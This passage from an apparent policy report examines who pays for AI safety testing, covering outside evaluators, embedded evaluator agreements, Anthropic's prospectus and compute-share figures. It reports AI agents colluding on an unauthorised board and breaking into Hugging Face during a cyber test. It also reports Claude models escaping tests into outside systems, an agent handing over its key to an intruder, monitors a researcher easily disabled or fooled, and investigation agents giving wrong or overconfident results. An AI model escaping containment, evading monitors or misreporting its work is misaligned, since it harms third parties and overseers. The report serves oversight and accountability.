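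Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would also help it persuade governments and other companies to require safeguards, but concluded in 2026 that this had mostly failed. It was uncertain about the results, which made them weak evidence for outsiders, and governments acted slowly. But the US Commerce Department acted quickly in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 days after its release, citing national security. The Future of Life Institute links the order to wider alarm about what recent models could do, but not to a particular test.

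These are good reasons not to demand a visible response to every result, but a developer that intended to ignore its tests could give the same reasons. Outsiders can tell the difference more easily if the developer states before the test which result would change the release and what it would then do. They can then check a negative result against the stated threshold and look at what the developer did the last time a result was positive.

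## Testing done by contractors, outside evaluators and governments

Outsiders also run many of the tests. Developers hire people to attack their models, nonprofits run tests with donors' money, and government institutes run them with taxpayers' money. Much of this cost is missing from developers' totals for safety spending. Developers usually pay vendors through general purchasing, where the expense may not be labeled as safety work, and they have no expense to record when donors or taxpayers pay.

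| Tester | Who usually pays | Where the cost appears |
|---|---|---|
| Contract red-teamers from a staffing or data vendor | The developer, by the hour or project | The vendor's invoice |
| People taking part in a bug bounty | The developer, for each accepted finding | Prize money only |
| Specialist security firm | The developer, by contract | The firm's invoice |
| Nonprofit evaluator | Donors, often with free tokens from the developer | The nonprofit's accounts |
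| Government institute | Taxpayers | The public budget |

### People paid to attack a model

A developer that needs many attackers quickly can hire them through a vendor, which pays them part of the fee it charges. Developers seldom publish the rates vendors charge. Redwood Research's example of a strong red team, mentioned earlier, had 100 full-time contractors. At a modest rate of $60 an hour, with each contractor working 1,800 hours a year, that team would cost the developer $10.8 million a year, and none of the contractors would appear in a count of its safety staff.

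Bug bounties hide labour in another way, because the developer pays only for successful searches. If 200 people each spend 20 hours looking for a jailbreak and one wins $30,000, the developer gets 4,000 hours of searching at $7.50 an hour, and 199 people are unpaid. The developer's accounts show only the prize, although the failed searches are also useful evidence that the safeguard is hard to break.

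Vendors that supply attacks can also supply training data, and Scale AI, a large data vendor, has sold both. A successful attack can become a training example when someone pairs it with the answer the model should have given. If one contract covers both services, even the developer may not know how much it paid for testing.

Developers have also paid outsiders to build tests. In July 2024 Anthropic announced a programme to fund third-party evaluations, saying that demand for good ones exceeded supply. *Anthropic cherche à financer une génération nouvelle et plus complète de benchmarks* reports that the company wanted tests of whether a model could carry out cyberattacks, improve weapons of mass destruction or manipulate people. It also wanted tests of how well a model could help with scientific research and converse in several languages. The programme could therefore fund measurements of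 ordinary product quality as well as hazard tests, and counting all of it as safety spending would include both.

### What the runs cost

The price of automated tests is easier to find, because developers publish their token prices. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites a total cost of $46,000 for 242 runs of AI agents on public benchmarks, or about $190 a run. Each run covers all the tasks in a benchmark, and the cost per run varies by a factor of up to 10,000 between benchmarks. Within a single benchmark, the choice of model, scaffold and token limit can change the cost a thousandfold.

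Those prices allow a rough estimate of what a demanding cyber test costs. The AI Security Institute allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated networks. Claude Opus 4.1, an older Anthropic model, cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. At those rates, ten attempts that used the full allowance would cost $15,000 if every token were input and $75,000 if every token were output. An agent rereads its own work many times, so the actual cost would be closer to $15,000, and discounts for repeated text could reduce it further. At the input price of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much weaker Google model, the same number of tokens would cost $100.

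Outside evaluators often use developers' models for free, and an accident at METR showed how much free use a developer may give. In August 2026, METR disclosed that a fault in code written largely by AI had silently switched off the login check on one of its applications, leaving it exposed to the internet for several days. An intruder asked an agent in the application for its key to a developer's models, and the agent revealed it. Over three weeks, the intruder used about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had granted to METR for free.

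That is thirteen times the cost of the 242 benchmark runs, and METR would not have recorded it as spending in its cash accounts. The developer probably lost less than $600,000, because the list price of a token includes a margin over the cost of the chips and electricity. Free credits therefore have at least two reasonable values: what the evaluator would have had to pay and what the developer gave up.

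### Tests that donors and taxpayers fund

METR's need for money grew quickly in 2026. In its November 2025 progress report, METR wrote that it could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026 for each of its three main lines of work (capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring), or $15 million in total. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since donors may pay a commitment over several years, and METR now also plans to investigate AI incidents. Money may no longer be the main constraint. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, chief executive Beth Barnes said METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the sum it had raised.

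METR refuses payment for its assessments and turns down donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, according to its *Why donate?*. Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR* names donors including Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. METR also receives public money, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* lists the UK's AI Security Institute among its backers. METR's staff have closer ties to the industry than its funding does. Several came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which is hard to avoid when few people elsewhere have the necessary experience.

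METR also depends on developers for access. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 assessments of models, company risk reports and incidents from March 2023 to September 2026, and labels 19 of them partnerships with a company. The other three, done without company involvement, all covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anybody can download. A developer that disliked METR's findings could decline the next partnership, though it could not cut METR's pay.

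Some of the donated work resembles a service that a company would otherwise have to buy from a security consultancy. In early 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving model and attacking the software that monitors the company's own AI agents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that disabling or fooling the monitors took only modest effort, although they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also had access to the researcher's notes. METR's donors paid for this test, which showed Anthropic where its monitors were weak. In October, an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research reported finding a number of new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring after another three weeks of attacks.

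Governments do similar work. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the security of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found two new software flaws, which they at first thought were useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent. The attack worked about half the time, and under certain conditions it would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

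This was useful red-teaming, but it was also ordinary product security. OpenAI's customers would not want an agent that strangers could take over, whatever they thought about catastrophic risk, and OpenAI says that such collaborations increase adoption of AI. The company contributed early access and presumably staff time, and the government supplied an expert team. OpenAI's spending therefore covered only a fraction of the work, and part of the benefit was commercial, which the government's budget would not show.

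### When a test reaches real systems

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 did damage that probably no testing budget had accounted for. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be working separately on a cyber test. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face's forensic analysis counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. OpenAI took at least a week from the first bad behaviour to discover that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

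Several organisations shared the cost of the response. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that OpenAI worked with the security company CrowdStrike, while outside forensic specialists supported Hugging Face. Unless OpenAI reimbursed it, Hugging Face paid to investigate another company's test. OpenAI's agents had also used accounts on four other outside services, whose owners presumably had to do some checking too. Fortune (2026) called the episode a public-relations crisis that was costing OpenAI millions.

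METR took no payment for its investigation at OpenAI, which was under no obligation to allow it. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces the opening of the report, which names two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee working under contract to METR. The three spent six days at OpenAI, or 18 person-days at most, and produced a report that Platformer puts at 91 pages. They could do this only by handing much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, who later wrote that these agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. In addition, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

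After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched its own records and found three unrelated cases in which Claude models had escaped from cyber tests and entered outside organisations' systems. OpenAI acknowledged other incidents involving the AI Security Institute and Irregular, a firm that specialises in testing models' cyber abilities, and said they were separate from the Hugging Face attack. Hiring a specialist therefore does not remove the risk of a model escaping from a test. It also raises the contractual question of whether the developer or the firm pays if a test harms a third party.

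The cost of the clean-up should not count as safety spending just because a safety test made it necessary. If it did, a developer that skimped on containment, broke into another company during a test and then hired forensic experts would report more safety spending than one whose tests stayed contained.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic

These incidents added to pressure to give outsiders access to more than a finished model in the weeks before its release. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised to bring independent evaluators into the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, but that Anthropic had since become more open.

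Anthropic announced its terms for outside evaluators on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can black out some material. The top tier adds access close to an employee's.

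METR is in the top tier. Six of its staff received company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data or legally privileged material, and they normally cannot see model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories, and METR can object publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the six evaluators' work.

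SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Capability thresholds cover this kind of danger, yet SecureBio needs permission to publish its review. Anthropic said it would consider widening SecureBio's rights afterwards.

The first large test of METR's rights was the November report, discussed earlier, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was allowed to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

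The agreement worked as Anthropic had promised, but readers still cannot check the reasoning. This is more serious because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have weighed it differently. The conflict will recur in any study of this subject, because the facts that best explain why a company is improving its models so quickly are also the ones a rival would most want.

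Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays directly for the work of Accenture, a consulting company whose AI business, Faculty, tests models and their safeguards. Anthropic was also discussing pilots in which nonprofits would use their own funds.

Accenture and Anthropic also announced a joint business group in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's criteria for a good evaluator include having no stake in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. A paid contractor with a joint sales operation probably does not meet them. Accenture may still do competent work, and it has thousands of other clients, but its findings about Claude deserve less trust when they suit both companies.

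Each of the two companies expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. That is far more than METR's $71 million, but outsiders will need to know what it includes. If Anthropic paid Accenture $50 million to test Claude, and Accenture spent it all on staff for the testing, both might report the $50 million as safety investment. The reported total would then be $100 million for $50 million of work.

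### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's promise of "deep access" to internal models and systems, which can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers. Each group's access depends on its task. The table draws on ITPro, Mother Jones and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

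| Evaluator | Task | Main restriction reported |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Covers only agreed models, periods and questions |
| METR | Look for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's tests missed, and check whether its monitoring recognises such behaviour | Narrower than the alignment assessment METR proposed in October |
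| Transluce | Judge whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are sufficient | Only pre-approved models, documents and researchers |
| Goodfire | Watch training runs from inside the model and help to correct unwanted behaviour | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Almost all of this work concerns what models tend to do and whether safeguards would catch them. It could reveal much about risks inside the company, but a total for dangerous capability evaluation should leave most of it out. In 2027, Transluce plans to study how OpenAI uses test results when deciding whether a model is ready for release, which is closer to the problem discussed in the last section.

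Apollo has published the most detail about its terms, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people will work within OpenAI for four months. Those 24 person-months are nearly 30 times the days the three investigators spent on site after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI provides the tools and computing power. Apollo will publish two reports, including the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the omissions weaken its conclusions.

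The rules on talking to staff are stricter. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. This gives some protection against a company that wants to hide a finding, but it does little to protect an employee who wants to raise a problem without management knowing. If employees outside the approved list approach Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) explains.

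Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told the US broadcaster NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. She and other researchers thought this fell well short of the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised in September. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation yet existed, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and thinks their investigations are valuable, but he does not think the arrangement meets Altman's pledge. On the published terms he is right, since METR's staff at Anthropic have much broader access than any of the four groups at OpenAI.

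Goodfire is the least like an auditor. It is a startup that sells tools for examining the inside of a model, and its work for OpenAI includes helping to debug training runs, which could improve training generally. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* relays a report that an OpenAI executive had proposed buying the company for more than $5 billion earlier in 2026, four times its valuation that February. Goodfire's managers decided that selling to several developers might be worth more in the long run. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, had invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025. Goodfire's work may be excellent, but these ties give the company too much at stake to judge either developer independently.

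The announcements give far more detail about access than about money. METR does not accept compensation for its risk assessments, so donors will presumably fund the salaries for its two assessments at OpenAI. If Goodfire is paid as a supplier, its fee could come from the same purchasing budget as any other software contract.

### Independence and the bill

An evaluator that refuses a developer's money gains credibility, but the developer then gets an assessment without bearing its full cost. Donors to METR are in effect subsidising companies with revenues in the tens of billions of dollars. They may think this worthwhile, because the public benefits from honest findings and the companies might not have paid for any. But a developer could cite many outside assessments as proof of its commitment to safety even though others had paid for most of them.

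If the developer pays the evaluator directly, the cost appears somewhere in the developer's accounts, and the company that creates the risk pays to measure it. The evaluator then has a reason to please its client. Guaranteeing the fee regardless of the findings removes some of this pressure, but the evaluator may still want the next contract.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners, whom regulators station inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider does. It admits that the comparison is imperfect, and payment is one of the differences. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is funded mainly by fees that the banks must pay. The examiner stays independent because a bank can't choose its examiner, set the examiner's questions or stop paying after a bad report. Anthropic and OpenAI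 chose their own evaluators, and their arrangements are voluntary.

A similar levy on AI developers would need a law, and a public body able to hire people whom METR already struggles to find. Evaluators could start disclosing costs sooner. They already state whether they took payment and whether the developer redacted anything important. They could also report the hours their staff worked and the list value of the credits they used, and say who supplied each. Publishing those figures would not make an evaluator more dependent on the developer, and few of the figures would help a rival build a better model.

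## What financial accounts and compute figures show

An evaluator can disclose only its own part of testing costs. The developer's part is in its accounts, which companies that only build AI have usually kept private. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed the prospectus discussed earlier, which a US company must publish before it sells shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026) notes that Anthropic would be the first standalone frontier developer to list, because OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027.

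### Anthropic's expenses

Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and an operating loss of $693 million, so its operating costs were about $17 billion. Compute and infrastructure accounted for $8.95 billion of this, nearly four times as much as a year earlier. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists cloud companies' fees, data centres, equipment leases and energy among the costs.

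*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes three main categories of expense. Cost of revenue covers running Claude for paying customers. Research and development is mostly compute for training and research, plus Anthropic's own use of Claude. Sales and marketing covers the share that cloud companies and other partners take when they resell Claude. Compute appears in all three, and Tom's Hardware estimated how Anthropic divided it.

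| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude (estimate, at most) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use (estimate, at least) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

None of these rows is for safety or testing. If Anthropic tested a new model's cyber abilities on its own chips, the cost would most likely be in the third row, with the cost of training the model. Some safety costs probably belong in the first row. The classifiers that screen customers' requests run whenever customers use the model, so Anthropic could reasonably treat them as a cost of serving customers.

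Outsiders cannot check even how Anthropic divides its compute between research and customers. The company describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic also commits to buying capacity long before it uses it, and when it signs a contract it may not yet know whether a given chip will be used to train a model, serve customers or run attacks on a simulated network. In an amendment of 2 November, it reported purchase commitments and leases of about $895.4 billion, the vast majority for compute and infrastructure, according to ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa con los resultados* (2026).

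Staff are the other large expense that the press has drawn from the filing. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026) reports personnel costs of $4.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, including $1.711 billion in the third quarter. If the personnel and compute figures don't overlap, Anthropic spent about $4.9 billion of its $17 billion on everything else, such as resellers' fees, advertising, lawyers, offices and contractors.

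Spending on contract red-teamers would be very hard to detect in that remainder. The team of 100 full-time contractors priced in the last section would cost $5.4 million over six months, or about 0.1% of the remainder, so Anthropic could double or dismiss the team without visibly changing the total.

The November amendment filled in most of the missing financial information, including third-quarter results and a table of contractual obligations that had been blank in the October version. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) notes that several blanks remained. Investors needed these additions to judge what the company earned and owed, but neither shows how much it spent on safety.

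### How accounting rules treat a test

US accounting rules define research as a planned search for new knowledge that could lead to a new or much better product, and development as the work of turning that knowledge into a design. They do not distinguish research that makes a product more capable from research that makes it safer. A company must disclose its total research and development expense for each period, but not the cost of each project.

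Research and development expense includes staff pay, materials, contracted services, the use of equipment and a reasonable share of overheads. If a chip can later serve customers, it has what accountants call an alternative future use. The company therefore spreads the chip's cost over several years and counts the depreciation as a research expense for as long as researchers use it. Suppose a $3 million server lasts five years and depreciates by $600,000 a year. If evaluators use it for a twentieth of one year, their tests add $30,000 in depreciation to research and development expense.

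Under the rule on contracted services, a developer normally accounts for a red-teaming firm's fee for attacking an unfinished model as it would the salary of an employee who did the same work. Anthropic relies on outside suppliers for some tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July to a misconfiguration in a third party's evaluation environment. Any fee for that environment would probably be part of research and development expense, alongside the much larger cost of training models.

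Timing can also change how a test is classified. The rules count tests that help to choose or evaluate a design as development, but exclude routine testing of products already in commercial production. A developer might therefore record a cyber evaluation as research before a release and as an ordinary operating cost when it repeats the evaluation monthly afterwards. This distinction fits AI models poorly because developers keep modifying them after release, so two companies could reasonably classify the same repeat test differently.

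A newer standard, ASU 2024-03, will require more detail. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting rules, issued it in November 2024. Public companies will have to show in a note how much of each relevant expense line in the income statement was employee compensation, depreciation, amortisation of intangible assets or purchases of inventory, with a further category for oil and gas. They must describe the remaining expenses in words, but do not have to give an amount for each. The standard applies to financial years that begin after 15 December 2026, and to quarterly reports a year later. A listed company with a calendar financial year would first publish the note in early 2028, in its accounts for 2027.

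The categories group spending by what the company paid for, such as labour or equipment, rather than by purpose, so the costs of a single cyber evaluation would be split across several of them.

| Part of the evaluation | Row in the new note |
|---|---|
| Pay of the evaluation team | Employee compensation |
| Use of chips the developer owns | Depreciation |
| Computing rented from a cloud company | Other expenses |
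| Contract red-teamers | Other expenses |
| Outside evaluator funded by donors | None |

Changes in these rows could easily mislead someone looking for safety spending. If a developer ran the same evaluations on $10 million of rented computing one year and on its own chips the next, "other expenses" would fall and depreciation would rise. If it replaced contract red-teamers with employees, compensation would rise without any increase in testing.

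Another rule comes closer to sorting costs by purpose. Since their 2024 accounts, US public companies have had to disclose a division's significant expenses if these are included in its profit or loss and regularly reported to the company's chief decision-maker, usually the chief executive. The rule also covers companies with only one division. If Anthropic's safety spending met these conditions, the company would have to publish the figure. But a company can avoid disclosure by not compiling the figure regularly, and an expense of one or two per cent of costs might not count as significant.

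These rules allow a developer to publish a safety total voluntarily, but it would have reasons to overstate the total to regulators and understate it to investors. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down its willingness to pay real costs for safety in the prospectus. If he is right, a low safety figure in a share offering would be as hard to trust as a high one in a policy paper.

### One week of research compute

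Anthropic has come closer to a figure for safety spending by measuring compute. In September it published the 6% share mentioned earlier, which is from the week of 13 to 20 July 2026.

The press described the result in ways that do not quite agree:

| Report | What the compute went to | What the percentage is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Safety work | 6% of computing power used for AI research, and 12% for research carried out by AI itself |
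| Infobae | Safety work such as alignment, interpretability or evaluation tests | 6% of compute for AI research and development, and 12% of the part guided by AI agents |
| Bloomberg | Safety monitoring | 6 to 12% of computing resources, depending on the type of research |

Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes the total more broadly than the other versions do, and the safety work more narrowly. A reader could take it to mean that up to 12% of all Anthropic's compute, including the part that serves customers, went to watching for misbehaviour. The same Anthropic post also described how the company monitors its AI agents, which may explain the wording. The Reuters and Infobae versions agree with each other and are probably closer to what Anthropic measured.

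Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) is the most specific source on evaluations and lists "evaluation tests" among the uses of safety compute. This suggests that Anthropic counted at least some dangerous capability evaluations in the 6%, though the term could also mean tests of a model's honesty or obedience. Infobae gives no separate share for evaluations, so they could account for most of the 6% or hardly any of it.

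When work serves safety and capability equally, Anthropic counts it as capability, which adds to the uncertainty. Soni reports that Anthropic called its figures conservative for this reason. If 5% of research compute had gone to such dual-use work, counting it as safety would have raised the safety share from 6% to 11%. Under this rule, Anthropic may have counted some dangerous capability evaluations as safety and others as capability.

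The figure is conservative only in how it treats these ties. In every other case, staff still had to judge which purpose was the main one, and a generous judgement could have raised the safety share. An outside check would be difficult. Dean and Larsen want companies to log the chip-hours, type of chip, model and data for each workload. They argue that their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means six percentage points of a company's compute, the possible error would be as large as Anthropic's entire safety share.

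#### Why the share is higher for AI-led research

The 12% figure applies to part of the research compute already covered by the 6%, so the two shares cannot be added. If AI-led research used a fraction *a* of research compute, and the safety share of the rest was *s*, then

0.12*a* + *s*(1 − *a*) = 0.06

AI-led research can therefore have used at most about half of the research compute, since otherwise its safety projects alone would have pushed the total above 6%. Anthropic has not given *a* in the press reports, but it separately found that Claude led 26% of research work in August. That figure is only a rough guide because it measures work, not compute, but if *a* were also 0.26, *s* would be about 3.9%.

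On those assumptions, the overall safety share would rise as AI took over more of the research, even if priorities within each kind of research stayed the same. If AI-led research grew from 26% to 50% of compute, the overall share would rise from 6% to about 8%. Anthropic could then report a one-third increase in its safety share that came entirely from automation. The share could instead fall if the new AI-led work was mostly ordinary capability research.

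#### Why one week may not be typical

Developers do much of their dangerous capability testing shortly before a release, so compute figures from a single week can be misleading. For example, a developer might release a model every 13 weeks and use 10% of its research compute for evaluations in the last four weeks but only 1% in the other nine. If total research compute is steady, the average is about 3.8%. An estimate from a quiet week would be about a quarter of that average, and one from a busy week would be more than twice the average.

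Anthropic plans to publish its measures regularly, which would reduce this problem. It also wants outside evaluators to monitor such metrics from inside the company. They could check whether the sampled week was typical and whether staff had classified the work consistently, both of which outsiders currently have to accept on trust.

Anyone repeating the measurements would still have to account for efficiency gains. Discussing OpenAI's figures on how well its models predict text, a METR employee posting in a personal capacity as Tenobrus argued that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seemed to come from using compute more efficiently. If a testing team likewise finds a way to run the same evaluation with half the tokens, its share of compute falls even though it learns just as much.

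### Why 6% does not give a dollar total

It is tempting to multiply the 6% by a figure from the prospectus. The result depends heavily on which figure one chooses.

| Calculation for the first half of 2026 | Result | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| 6% of training, research and internal use | $356 million | The base is an estimate that includes more than AI research |
| 6% of all compute and infrastructure | $537 million | It applies a research share to customer service |
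| 12% of all compute and infrastructure | $1.07 billion | It applies the share for AI-led research to everything |

Someone who relied on Bloomberg's wording could reach the last result, which is three times the first. Even the first requires several assumptions. The sample week was in July, outside the half-year, so applying its 6% to January to June assumes that the company divided its research compute in the same way throughout. The $5.93 billion also includes internal uses of Claude that may have had nothing to do with AI research.

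Converting compute to money also assumes that safety researchers use equally expensive compute. Anthropic uses four kinds of chip from different suppliers, and their costs will differ. If safety researchers mainly use older chips while the newest ones train the next model, 6% of the chip-hours might account for only 4% of the spending. Anthropic could weight chip-hours by computing power, as a fair comparison would probably require, but cost does not always rise with computing power. A test environment that needs many ordinary processors might add to infrastructure costs but hardly affect a measure based on AI chips.

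The estimates in the table also conflict with another of Anthropic's figures. The company expects to invest at least $1 billion in safety over five years, which averages $100 million per half-year. The lowest estimate in the table is more than three times that amount. Anthropic may have left its existing research compute out of the $1 billion, or "at least" may allow for a much larger sum. The two figures cannot be compared until the company says what each includes.

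#### What the compute share leaves out

A compute share leaves out staff pay, which could be a large omission. Anthropic spent $3.1 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026. If a tenth of that was for safety, a figure invented for illustration, it would be about $310 million, almost as much as the lowest estimate for compute.

Staff costs are also hard to interpret because they include shares as well as wages. TechRadar reports that about $1.1 billion of the $1.711 billion in third-quarter personnel costs was stock-based compensation. At the company's average across about 5,300 employees, an evaluation team of 50 would cost $65 million a year, of which $42 million would be stock. When the company's valuation rises, granting the same number of shares costs more, so the team's recorded cost could rise sharply even if it ran no more tests. A developer that reported only cash pay would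 show a much smaller total for the same people.

The compute share also excludes contractors' fees and work that donors or taxpayers fund. The free tokens that developers give METR use the developers' compute, but Anthropic could classify them as safety research, external use or something else.

#### What a test costs in lost sales

Accounts record what a company paid for its chips, which may be far less than the revenue it gave up by using them for tests. In the prospectus, Anthropic says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment" in which customers want more than it can supply. In the first half of the year, it spent $2.38 billion on compute for paying customers and took in $16.29 billion in revenue, or about $6.80 for each dollar of that compute. If the chips used for evaluations could have served customers at that average rate instead, $1 million of compute for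 testing would have meant giving up as much as $6.8 million in revenue.

The real loss would probably be smaller, because extra capacity might have gone to less profitable customers and Anthropic would have had to pay resellers part of the revenue. But some loss is likely whenever compute is scarce, so a developer's managers may think testing costs more than its accounts show. The potential loss of revenue also gives them a stronger reason to cut tests short when a model is selling well.

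The same spending can look trivial or substantial depending on the denominator. The $356 million estimate was calculated as 6% of research and internal compute, but it is about 2% of the $17 billion it cost to run the company. It is 0.4% of the $80.7 billion net loss for the half-year, but Hindustan Times reports that $72.4 billion of that loss came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments, mainly because Anthropic had become more valuable. The revaluation did not fund any research, so safety spending as a share of the net loss would be meaningless.

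### OpenAI's 20% pledge and other developers' figures

In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety compute. It pledged 20% of "the compute we've secured to date", to be used over the next four years, to a new Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team's job was to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people.

OpenAI's promise, as worded, could mean much less than 20% of all its compute, which is how many people remember it. Suppose the company had 100 units of compute in the first year and doubled its capacity annually, for a total of 1,500 units over four years. The team would get 300 units if it received 20% of all compute over that period. It would get 80 units, or about 5% of the total, if it received 20% of the original capacity each year. If OpenAI meant 20% of one year's original capacity, spread over four years, the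 team would get only 20 units, or about 1%.

Even the smaller promises might have been valuable to a research team, but OpenAI apparently fell short. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left and OpenAI dissolved the team, less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike's statement supports their account, but OpenAI published no record of the team's compute that outsiders could check.

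The pledge was also mainly for alignment research. OpenAI announced a separate Preparedness team in October 2023 to assess dangerous capabilities, so the company could have kept its promise without spending any more on those tests. Anthropic's July measurement is better evidence of effort because it covers compute the company had already used. But Anthropic has not promised to keep the share at 6%, and a company that wants credit for a continuing commitment would need to publish a target and regular results.

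Other large developers are harder to compare because Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratories belong to companies whose research and development expense also covers products such as phones and headsets. Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate in January 2024 that Meta had invested more than $20 billion in safety and security since 2016, including about $5 billion in the previous year. He was testifying about the protection of children on social media, and the total was mostly for keeping Meta's platforms safe. Comparing it with Anthropic's 6% would make Meta look far more generous without showing what Meta spent on testing AI models for dangerous capabilities.

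In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures on how well the company's models predict text after their first stage of training, and proposed that developers use this as a common measure of progress. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Pachocki acknowledged the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. The figures help outsiders follow the pace of development, but they describe the models OpenAI's compute produces, not how much of that compute goes to safety. OpenAI could publish that share too, and doing so would probably help competitors less than the figures it has already released.

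## Rules for classifying the spending, applied to one example

If OpenAI did publish a safety share, it would have to decide which of its tests to count. Manufacturers, environmental statisticians and the statisticians who measure research have all had to classify testing. Their conventions suggest several workable rules for AI developers, but they were designed for other problems, and none fits AI testing completely.

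### How other fields classify tests

Manufacturers use quality costing to track what they spend on avoiding, finding and repairing defects. *Cost of Quality (COQ)*, a guide from the American Society for Quality (ASQ), divides this spending into four groups. Prevention costs cover planning, specifications and training that keep defects from occurring. Appraisal costs cover checking materials and products against specifications. Internal failure costs, such as scrap and rework, come from defects the company finds before delivery. External failure costs, such as warranty claims, come from defects customers find. ASQ credits Armand Feigenbaum, who managed manufacturing and quality control at General Electric, with the first text to divide the costs this way.

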